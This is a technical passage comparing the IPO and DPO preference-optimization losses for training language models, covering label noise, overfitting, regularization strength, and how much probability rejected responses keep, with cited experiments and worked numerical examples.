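As in IPO's loss, the linear term rewards a larger margin, and the quadratic term restrains it if $f''(0)$ is positive. The expansion is exact for IPO, whose loss has no further terms. Tang and colleagues conclude that all the losses resemble IPO near the reference model, with the ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ setting the strength of the restraint. The ratio is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses. Tang and colleagues derive their rule for converting DPO's $\beta$ into IPO's $\tau$ from this factor of two.

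The approximation has a minimum at $h = |f'(0)|/(f''(0)\,\beta)$. For DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 this is 20, the same target that the conversion rule gives. At a margin of 5, the approximate and true slopes agree to within 1 per cent. At 10, the approximate slope is −0.025 and the true slope is −0.027. At 20, the approximate slope is zero, but the true slope is −0.012, about a quarter of its starting value, so the margin keeps growing. At 40, the approximate slope is +0.05, equal and opposite to its starting value, while the true slope is still slightly negative. An experiment that ends while most margins are below 10 would therefore reveal little about the difference between this DPO loss and the IPO loss that matches it at the start.

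The hinge loss is an exception because it is linear around zero. Its quadratic term is therefore zero, so nothing restrains the margin until it reaches the corner at $1/\beta$.

### Wrong labels: the final margin and the pull

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels are noisy in various settings. IPO has a reputation for coping with such noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) states that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence under IPO, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes IPO as addressing overfitting by assuming noise in the preference data. But the IPO loss contains no noise rate and treats correct and incorrect labels identically. Whether a wrong label has bounded influence depends on which quantity one measures.

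The claim is correct by one measure, the pair's final margin. On a mislabelled pair in isolation, IPO stops increasing the margin at its target, while DPO keeps increasing it.

Statisticians usually use "influence" differently, to mean how hard a single data point can pull on the fit. By that measure, squared loss is the standard example of a non-robust loss, since one extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs which response is better, so that $h$ is −20 on a mislabelled pair. IPO's slope is then −50, five times its starting value. DPO's slope is −0.088, less than twice its starting value, and it can never exceed $\beta$ in size. Liang and colleagues criticize DPO because its weight on a pair rises with the disagreement between policy and label, which amplifies noise. This criticism applies more strongly to IPO because its weight has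 no upper limit.

The finite target does limit this pull indirectly. With data of the kind that IPO's derivation assumes, the best policy's margins all lie between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. A mislabelled pair's margin can then be no lower than −10, where the slope is −30, three times its starting value. But margins can pass this limit during training, or when a shared network pushes a pair's margin further than its own data would.

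#### One label in ten flipped

Uniform label noise also changes the optimum differently for the two losses. If raters would always prefer the first response in a pair, and 10 per cent of the pair's labels are flipped at random, the labels look like those from raters who split nine to one, so the earlier formulas for a split vote apply. For a flip rate of $\eta$, IPO's best margin is $(1 - 2\eta)/(2\tau)$, which here is 0.8 of the target, or 4. DPO's is $\ln 9/\beta$, or about 22. Liang and colleagues, who derive both results, call a loss noise-tolerant if flipping labels leaves its best policy unchanged. Neither loss qualifies, but IPO's best margin shrinks by a fifth, while DPO's goes from infinite to finite.

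At these optima, each wrong label pulls nine times as hard as each correct one under both losses, because one wrong label must balance nine correct ones. The losses differ in the margin at which this balance occurs.

For IPO, the factor of $1 - 2\eta$ is the same for every pair, however divided the raters are. Random flips move every preference probability towards one half by the same proportion, so they shrink every difference between average win rates by the same factor. Training on the noisy data therefore has the same best policy as training on clean data with $\tau$ raised to $\tau/(1-2\eta)$, which is 0.125 here. The flips do not change the ranking of responses relative to the reference model, and a developer who knew the flip rate could compensate by lowering $\tau$. DPO has no such simple correction, because flips reduce its margin most on the pairs where raters agree most. With one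 label in ten flipped, its best margin on a pair that splits 80 to 20 falls by about a quarter, from 13.9 to 10.5.

*RoLNiP* (2023), on learning from noisy pairwise comparisons, gives a sufficient condition for a loss to be noise-tolerant in the strict sense, which is that the loss under one label and the loss under the opposite label add up to a constant $K$. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, the expected loss is then $(1-\eta)L + \eta(K - L)$, or $(1-2\eta)L$ plus a constant, which is minimized at the same point as $L$ as long as $\eta$ is less than half. Neither the squared nor the logistic loss meets the condition, and the only convex losses that do are straight lines.

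The sigmoid loss $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which Liang and colleagues use as the basis of their method, ROPO, also meets this condition. But the property that makes it robust to random flips also makes it insensitive to real disagreement. If raters prefer one response 51 per cent of the time, the sigmoid loss is smallest at an infinite margin, just as it would be if they were unanimous. Liang and colleagues keep a small DPO term in their loss partly for this reason.

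#### Training with flipped labels

Liang and colleagues also trained models on two dialogue datasets and one of Reddit summaries (TL;DR) after flipping 20 or 40 per cent of the labels. They chose the training settings using the data without added noise, then had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with a fixed set of answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model and dataset | DPO, no flips | DPO, 40% flipped | IPO, no flips | IPO, 40% flipped |
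|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 51.6 |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, IPO's win rate fell less than DPO's in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three. With 20 per cent flipped, it fell less in four, more in one and by the same amount in one. Many of these differences are small, and a win rate near one half has a standard error of about two points when measured on 500 prompts, as it was for TL;DR. The exception is Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, where DPO lost 22 points and IPO lost 3. IPO's finite target may therefore prevent some collapses, but these results don't show that IPO is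 generally robust to wrong labels.

Random flips are also the easiest kind of noise for IPO to handle, because they shrink every margin equally. If raters wrongly favour shorter answers, the errors all point the same way, and longer answers lose ground to shorter ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both kinds of error. Its method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margin would shift a lot after a small change to the policy. Such pairs are more likely than others to be mislabelled, and GAPO scored higher than methods designed for noisy labels at every flip rate tested.

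### Curvature and the distance from the best policy

Unlike a logistic loss, a squared loss also has constant curvature, meaning that its slope changes at the same rate everywhere. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) use this to argue for IPO in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. Offline training only brings the loss close to its minimum, and they ask how far the resulting policy can be from the best one.

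Where the loss is flat, a policy can be quite far from the best margin with little increase in loss. In DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, if raters split evenly, the best margin is 0, and an error of 1.4 in the margin raises the expected loss by about 0.0025. If 99.3 per cent of raters agree, the best margin is 50, and a policy can miss it by 10 for the same increase in loss.

Their theorem makes five assumptions:

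- Log-probabilities are bounded, so that every margin lies between $-R$ and $R$.
- A single policy $\pi^*$ in the class being trained has the best possible margin for every prompt and pair at once. They call this realizability.
- The loss is proper, meaning that its best margin on a pair is a fixed function of the preference probability. The squared and logistic losses both qualify.
- The dataset covers the responses that $\pi^*$ would give. The mean squared error in log-probability on those responses, after centring, is at most $C$ times the error on the dataset.
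- Around $\pi^*$, the expected loss curves upwards with a curvature of at least $c$.

If a policy's expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Here the KL divergence averages over responses from $\pi^*$, so it is large when the trained policy gives too little probability to responses that $\pi^*$ favours. Each term grows as $c$ shrinks. Rescaling the loss changes nothing, because it multiplies $\varepsilon$ and $c$ by the same number.

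For IPO's loss, the curvature with respect to $h$ is 2 at every margin. For DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 it is 0.0025 at a margin of 0, about 0.00007 at 50 and 0.0000005 at 100. As Agarwal and colleagues note, DPO's curvature constant falls exponentially as the range of margins widens, and DPO's own training widens that range. (In their summarization runs, margins averaged about 73 at the end with DPO and under 5 with IPO.)

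The theorem shows why a nearly minimal DPO loss guarantees little, but it does not establish that IPO's policy is better. The benchmark $\pi^*$ depends on the loss, so the bound for IPO measures the distance to IPO's own best policy. The factor $e^R$ also makes the bound too loose to predict actual values. The theorem requires every log-probability to be at most $R/4$ in absolute value, and a response of a few dozen tokens can have a log-probability of −50. $R$ would then be at least 200, which makes $e^R$ at least about $7 \times 10^{86}$.

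Agarwal and colleagues concede a further weakness. For the squared loss, realizability corresponds to raters whose preference probability is linear in the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y \succ y') = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

They call this less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9. Each comparison implies a reward gap of 0.8, so the gap between A and C is 1.6 and A should beat C with probability 1.3, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model gives 0.988. IPO can still train on comparisons from such raters, but no policy meets the realizability assumption exactly. The published version of the paper includes a variant of the theorem for approximate realizability.

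### Can the gradients become too steep?

Because the loss has constant curvature, its slope steepens without limit away from the target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* objects that this can destabilize stochastic gradient descent. The loss depends on the reference model's log-odds and on $1/(2\tau)$, both of which can be arbitrarily large, so its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep it gets, can also be arbitrarily large.

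*AMaPO* (2025) writes IPO's slope as twice the gap between the policy's log-odds and the sum of the reference model's log-odds and the target margin. The policy starts training with the same log-odds as the reference model, so these cancel and only the target margin remains. The initial slope is therefore $-1/\tau$ for every pair, however strongly the reference model favours one response.

The initial slope depends on $\tau$ and is −100 when $\tau$ is 0.01, but the conference version of the loss removes this dependence with an extra factor of $\tau$. Rescaling cannot stop the slope from growing with distance from the target, so a badly misfitted pair can still dominate a batch. Developers commonly clip gradients to limit the size of each step, but if one pair supplies most of a batch's gradient, clipping also shrinks the contribution of the other pairs.

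Whether the margin settles at the target also depends on the step size. To a first approximation, one step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the margin by $-k\,L'(h)$, where $k$ is the learning rate times the squared length of $\nabla_\theta h$. For IPO, each step multiplies the distance to the target by $1 - 2k$. When $k$ is 0.05, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. When $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, the margin overshoots the target at every step, by a smaller amount each time. Above 1, the overshoots grow and training diverges. The curvature of DPO's loss never exceeds $\beta^2/4$, so DPO stays stable with larger steps. Even if the learning rates are adjusted so that both methods take the same first step, DPO's limit for stable training is four times as high as IPO's when $\tau$ and $\beta$ are equal.

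A bounded slope does not guarantee smooth training either, because $\nabla_\theta h$ can be large. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found frequent gradient spikes in offline preference training on the full dataset. Training was much smoother, at the same effective data budget, on a selection of pairs that discounted those with sharp local curvature. According to the paper, a large gradient can come from an informative error or from a pair whose margin is very sensitive to the parameters. Under IPO the two factors multiply, so the largest updates come from pairs that are both far from the target and sensitive. The objection holds for such pairs, although in Agarwal and colleagues' runs the logistic loss collapsed and the squared loss stayed stable.

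## Overfitting when one response always wins

The case for IPO rests on pairs in which one response wins every recorded comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits such pairs, matching the recorded preferences so closely that the pull towards the reference model disappears. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most pairs have only one label, so the data show one response winning 100 per cent of the time.
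2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a certain preference requires an infinite difference in reward.
3. An infinite difference in reward outweighs the KL penalty, however large $\beta$ is.
4. DPO's best policy therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, even if many raters would have preferred it.

IPO replaces the infinite difference with a bounded one. This prevents the overfitting only if a policy with bounded margins also stays near the reference model, which requires a separate argument.

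### Why the KL penalty gives way

The KL penalty is bounded. If the reference model makes two responses equally likely, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69. The penalty is then at most $0.69\beta$, which can't offset an infinite difference in reward.

If the difference in reward between the two responses is finite, the best policy always leaves the rejected response some probability. Suppose a policy that always gives the chosen response shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the rejected one. Its expected reward falls by $\varepsilon$ times the difference in reward, while its KL divergence falls by about $\varepsilon(\log(1/\varepsilon) + 1)$. Because the logarithm grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the reduction in the KL penalty exceeds the loss in reward when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts DPO, whose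 implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, with IPO, which maximizes bounded preferences.

The penalty weakens well before preferences become certain. The next table shows the regularization strength needed to keep the less popular of two responses at a probability of 0.1 when the reference model gives each 0.5.

| Share of raters preferring the other response | DPO's $\beta$ | IPO's $\tau$ |
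|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.137 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 0.223 |
| 0.9999 | 4.19 | 0.228 |
| 1 | no value is enough | 0.228 |

A $\tau$ of 0.228 is enough however one-sided the preferences are. No single $\beta$ offers the same guarantee.

The true preferences don't have to be one-sided, either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair on which 80 per cent of raters would agree, but for which the few labels collected are unanimous. A single label is always unanimous. For two responses, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the possible results from three labels are as follows.

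| Votes for and against the more popular response | Chance | DPO's best margin | IPO's best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 51.2% | infinite | 5 |
| 2–1 | 38.4% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1–2 | 9.6% | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| 0–3 | 0.8% | infinitely negative | −5 |

If the developer knew the true share of 80 per cent, the best margins would be 13.9 for DPO and 3 for IPO. IPO's margin is wrong in every row, but the four values average 3, weighted by their probabilities, because the margin is proportional to the lead in the vote. DPO's margins have no finite average because a unanimous vote makes the margin infinite. Even with ten raters, all ten would favour the more popular response 11 per cent of the time.

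### How a separate reward model can help

Ordinary RLHF uses the same labels and Bradley-Terry formula as DPO, so in theory it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that when the reward model's loss has a minimum and training reaches it, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, even if the raters' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards. In practice, reward models underfit the data, partly because developers regularize them, so their rewards stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final policy near the reference model, and they point out that DPO loses it because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

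*The Importance of Online Data* shows that if every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of RLHF's best policy from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the best policy's gain in reward over it must be at least as large as the penalty, and that gain can't exceed $2R$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. Assuming bounded scores is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. The same reasoning applies to IPO's objective, whose reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL divergence of its best policy is at most $1/\tau$.

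A separate reward model also lets the developer stop reward training early, while the scores are moderate, and then train the policy on those scores for as long as necessary. In DPO, a single network is both the reward model and the policy, so stopping early to keep the implicit rewards moderate also cuts short the policy's training.

Fisch and colleagues therefore reintroduce the reward model, but not reinforcement learning. They train the reward model on the preference pairs, then fit the policy with a squared loss whose target is the difference between the two responses' scores, divided by $\beta$. The targets are finite for any reward model with finite scores. They describe IPO as the special case in which the chosen response always scores 1 and the rejected response 0.

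### Three responses and three comparisons

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a problem small enough to solve exactly. It has no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. The dataset contains three comparisons: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The policy consists of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities, and the reference model gives each response equal probability.

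They trained this policy with each loss for 18,000 steps, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated every run with ten random seeds, which gave nearly identical curves. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO kept probability spread across the responses when regularization was strong.

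IPO's end point is the least-squares compromise described earlier for three ranked responses. The margins of a over b and of b over c are two thirds of the target, and the margin of a over c is four thirds of it. The resulting probabilities are:

| Method | Target margin | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, $\tau = 10$ | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| IPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
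| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 5 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| DPO, any $\beta$ | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

IPO's finite target lets the developer make the policy less one-sided by choosing a larger $\tau$, but at a $\tau$ of 0.1 the policy is nearly as one-sided as DPO's.

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six losses. At a $\beta$ of 1, the policy still converged on response a under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but stayed closer to uniform under the hinge, truncated squared and squared losses. Avoiding the extreme solution therefore doesn't require IPO, since any loss that stops increasing the margin at a finite value also avoids it in this setting.

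Fisch and colleagues found that IPO can lower a response's probability when it wins another comparison. If the dataset contains only the comparisons of a with b and of b with c, the policy can meet both targets exactly, which makes a's margin over c twice the target. Adding the comparison that a beats c shrinks this margin to four thirds of the target. At a $\tau$ of 1, a's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.45. They object that the extra comparison should increase confidence that a is better than c. In IPO's defence, 0.45 is the correct answer for its stated objective. The dataset with two comparisons gives a different answer because it breaks the assumption that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution. Real datasets often break this assumption too, so the defence is of limited use to a developer.

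### Four responses and a doubtful difference

Another example in the same paper has four responses and raters who disagree. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $y_2$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| $y_3$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
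| $y_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The first three responses form a cycle in which $y_1$ usually beats $y_2$, $y_2$ usually beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ usually beats $y_1$. The fourth, $y_4$, beats each of the others three times out of four. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that with $\tau = 0.1$, IPO picks $y_4$, while DPO picks $y_1$ because $y_1$ has a 0.99 probability of beating $y_2$, which gives large log-odds.

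The result for IPO agrees with the table. With a uniform reference model and every pair equally common, IPO's best policy gives $y_4$ a probability of 0.78 and $y_1$ a probability of 0.12.

The result for DPO does not. DPO's loss is at its minimum when the average win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each response equals its recorded average. A response's predicted average rises with its reward, so the rewards must rank the responses by average win rate, and $y_4$ comes first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this for DPO with plentiful data, and notes that IPO uses the same average as its objective. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem for reward models. Solving DPO's equations for this table gives $y_4$ a reward about 0.85 higher than $y_1$'s. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this is a margin of about 8.5, and $y_4$ gets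 a probability above 0.999.

Averaging the log-odds directly, as in the general objective from which IPO is derived, also ranks $y_4$ first, with 0.82 against 0.60 for $y_1$. The stated preferences do not put $y_1$ ahead, although an unrepresentative sample of comparisons could have done so in training. The example is better evidence that DPO concentrates the policy more than IPO does at the same regularization strength. When both methods have a finite optimum on the same data, they rank the responses in the same order relative to the reference model.

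### Finite training and conflicting labels

One objection to this argument is that DPO reaches its extreme solution only with unlimited training and labels that never conflict, whereas real training runs end and raters disagree. Tang and colleagues remark that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses such as DPO's behave reasonably well when preferences vary.

For a single prompt, DPO's margins grow without limit whenever the responses fall into two groups and one group wins every recorded comparison with the other, because raising the winning group's probabilities relative to the other group's always lowers the loss. Conflicting comparisons can prevent this by forming a cycle. If the three comparisons had been a over b, b over c and c over a, both DPO and IPO would have stayed at the reference model. But a prompt with only one recorded pair always has a winning group,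 even if raters in general are divided.

In a neural network, different prompts share parameters, so fitting the label on one prompt can also worsen the fit on another. A large enough model can avoid this conflict too, by fitting all the labels at once. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels that no linear rule could predict perfectly. When the model has more effective parameters than there are training examples, some setting of the parameters fits every training label, including the noise, and gradient descent increases the parameters without limit. The result concerns linear models, but language models usually have far more parameters than there are preference pairs.

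The problem also arises in finite training. A margin of 20 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by nearly 500 million, and DPO's loss continues to fall as the margin grows further.

Large margins do less harm in ordinary classification, where only the sign of the output decides the answer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when some linear rule fits every label, logistic loss drives a classifier's parameters to infinity while their direction slowly approaches the rule with the widest margin. Test accuracy can keep improving long after the training loss is tiny. In DPO, the size of the margin also matters because it sets the relative probabilities of the model's responses.

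### Early stopping as regularization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also limit overfitting by stopping a DPO run early. Theoretical work by Wu and colleagues supports this practice. In their setting, a well-chosen stopping time brings the model's predicted probabilities close to the true ones as the dataset grows. Training to convergence instead makes the expected logistic loss on new data infinite and leaves the predicted probabilities permanently wrong.

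They also compare early stopping with an explicit penalty on the squared size of the parameters. For smooth convex losses, each stopping time has a matching penalty strength for which the ratio of the two solutions' sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. If the comparison carries over from convex problems to neural networks, a DPO run that stops early can resemble one with a penalty on its distance from the reference model.

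The stopping time in these proofs depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows, so a developer has to estimate when to stop from held-out data. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* warns against using the held-out logistic loss for this, because it can rise while accuracy is still improving.

Early stopping also applies the same limit to every pair. Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO in a simple model that treats a response as an unordered collection of words. They find that the chosen response's probability falls faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves pairs whose responses differ more undertrained. IPO's target limits each pair separately, so a pair that reaches it quickly can stay there while training continues on the others.

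This advantage may be small in practice. When Tang and colleagues varied both $\beta$ and the number of steps in their summarization experiments, DPO, IPO and the other losses reached similar peak performance at similar KL divergences. The original IPO paper can't settle the matter, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work, although they considered their small examples sufficient to prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences. Those examples show that the loss has the optimum the theory predicts, but not how a network with shared parameters behaves when the data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

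### Does a bounded margin keep the policy close?

IPO's loss contains a squared penalty, $h^2$, in place of the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues show that the two are closely related. If both responses in each pair came from the current policy, the gradients would satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\, h(y,y')^2\big].$$

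(The derivative on the right treats the sampled responses as fixed.) The squared penalty would then pull the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. But offline training uses responses from a dataset, so the penalty restrains the policy directly on those responses and only indirectly on the ones the policy now produces.

#### A policy that slides along a line

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference using points on a line as responses. The reference model is a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves), centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The dataset comes from a mixture of three narrower Gaussians at random positions. The policy is the reference model shifted by a distance $c$, and training can change only $c$.

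Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero when $c$ is zero. Between −1 and 1, however, the squared penalty has several other low points, some far from zero. Gradient descent that starts near one of these would settle there and leave the KL divergence high.

A shift of 0.8 shows how this can happen. It moves the policy's peaks to 0, 0.8 and 1.6, so two of them land on peaks of the reference model. Suppose the dataset contains only responses near 0 and 0.8. The policy and the reference model give these responses similar probabilities, and the margin between the responses is only about 0.6. But the policy produces responses near 1.6 about 30 per cent of the time, and the reference model almost never does. The KL divergence is about 9.6.

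The example gives little evidence of how often this happens in real training, which starts at the reference model rather than at a distant low point.

#### Measurements on a summarization model

Tang and colleagues then measured both quantities while training a 700-million-parameter model on human preference data to summarize text. They trained with the squared loss at a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps, measuring every 200 steps at first and every 2,000 later.

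With strong regularization, the squared penalty stayed low, and the KL divergence rose and fell with it. With weak regularization, the penalty grew quickly, and the KL divergence followed it much less closely. The choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence when $\beta$ was small, but when $\beta$ was large, the squared and truncated squared losses kept it lower than the others did.

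Even where the two measures agreed, the KL divergence was about ten times the squared penalty, which Tang and colleagues define as half the average of $h^2$. The squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying more drastically, but both ranges are hundredfold. The difference in size is more informative, because for small changes to the policy, the KL divergence would be only about half the squared penalty if the dataset's responses came from the policy itself. The policy had therefore probably moved much further from the reference model on its own responses than on those in the dataset.

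#### Penalizing the KL divergence directly

*The Importance of Online Data* tests a remedy for the same weakness in DPO. Its method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. Like DPO, IPO regularizes the policy on the recorded responses, so it could plausibly benefit too, but the experiment did not include it. Unlike offline methods, HyPO has to generate text during training.

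A low KL divergence does not fully prevent overfitting either. Suppose a policy gives 1 per cent probability to a response whose probability under the reference model is $e^{-100}$, and otherwise matches the reference model. Its KL divergence is only about 0.94, although the reference model would almost never produce one in a hundred of its answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes KL regularization too weak to prevent overoptimization when the data cover few of the possible responses. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm and so becomes enormous in this example.

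IPO's constraint is also looser than KL regularization because it applies to pairs of responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not either probability on its own. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur even when a pair is exactly at its target margin.

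## What probability the rejected response keeps

When a pair reaches its target margin, the odds between its two responses are fixed. Setting $h = 1/(2\tau)$ in the definition of the margin and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi(\text{chosen})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}\; e^{-1/(2\tau)}.$$

IPO multiplies the reference model's odds for the rejected response by a factor that depends only on $\tau$. This factor is about 1/148 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 0.61 when $\tau$ is 1. If only two responses exist and the reference model makes them equally likely, the rejected one keeps a probability of $\sigma(-1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.7 per cent when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 38 per cent when $\tau$ is 1.

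### How often a discouraged response appears

A deployed model answers many times, so it may produce the rejected response even if that response's residual probability is only 0.7 per cent. If the rejected response has probability $q$, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent answers is $1-(1-q)^N$. The next table gives this chance for two equally likely responses.

| $\tau$ | Target margin | Residual probability | At least once in 1,000 answers | At least once in a million answers |
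|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.67% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.0045% | 4.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0362 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.0271 | 18.5 | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Halving $\tau$ squares the factor $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$, so modest changes in $\tau$ have large effects. A residual probability of one in a million requires a $\tau$ of about 0.036. That $\tau$ also weakens the regularization on every other pair, including those where the rater barely had a preference, unless the developer sets a separate, larger target for the most serious pairs.

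The chances in the table apply when the model samples from its full distribution. Developers often cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which can lower these chances. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and the total probability of all the wordings is what matters to a user.

### A floor under every response

The closed form for IPO's best policy gives a more general guarantee. Written with its normalizing constant, it is

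$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \mu)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,p(y' \succ \mu)/\tau}\big].$$

A response's average probability of winning lies between 0 and 1. The exponential in the numerator is therefore at least 1, and $Z$, an average of such exponentials, is at most $e^{1/\tau}$. It follows that

$$\pi^*(y) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-1/\tau}.$$

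The ideal IPO policy therefore never reduces a response's probability to zero. However badly a response does with raters, it keeps at least 37 per cent of its reference probability when $\tau$ is 1, and at least 1/22,000 of it when $\tau$ is 0.1. Most responses stay well above this minimum. For example, if there are two equally likely responses and $\tau$ is 0.1, the response that always loses keeps about 1/75 of its reference probability. A response gets close to the minimum only if it loses almost every comparison while the reference model's usual answers win almost all of theirs.

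DPO has no such floor on unanimous pairs, because its best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Whether the floor is desirable depends on the response. A response that a fifth of raters would have preferred should keep some probability, but if the response contains working instructions for a weapon, the floor keeps its probability above zero when the developer wanted to remove it.

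### When zero loss leaves the wrong response ahead

Because the target margin is relative to the reference model, a policy can meet it and still give the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.8, and the target margin is 1 ($\tau = 0.5$). Training to zero loss multiplies the odds of the chosen response by $e$, from 0.25 to about 0.68, so the policy gives the two responses probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.60. The chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one only if the target margin exceeds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which requires $\tau$ to be below about 0.36.

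*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* studies this as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one. A policy at the target margin, $1/(2\tau)$, ranks the pair correctly when $c$ is at least $-1/(2\tau)$. The paper proves that, in this case, an IPO loss of at most $(c + 1/(2\tau))^2$ guarantees the right order. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response about 55 times as likely as the chosen one, $c$ is −4. With a target of 5, the loss starts at 25 and has to fall to 1 before the guarantee applies.

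DPO can in principle reverse any pair, because its margin can grow as far as necessary, but it seldom does. The same paper reports an experiment in which Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, was trained with DPO on a dataset of conversations. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already correct. Published models show the same weakness. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly on one validation set, while a perfectly optimized model would have reached 99 per cent at the median setting of $\beta$.

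Length explains part of the difficulty. An answer with 50 extra tokens can easily be $e^{50}$ times less likely than a shorter one, and a margin of 5 is too small to reverse the order of such a pair. When the score was averaged per token, Zephyr's accuracy rose to 54 per cent, while the median ideal accuracy stayed at 98 per cent.

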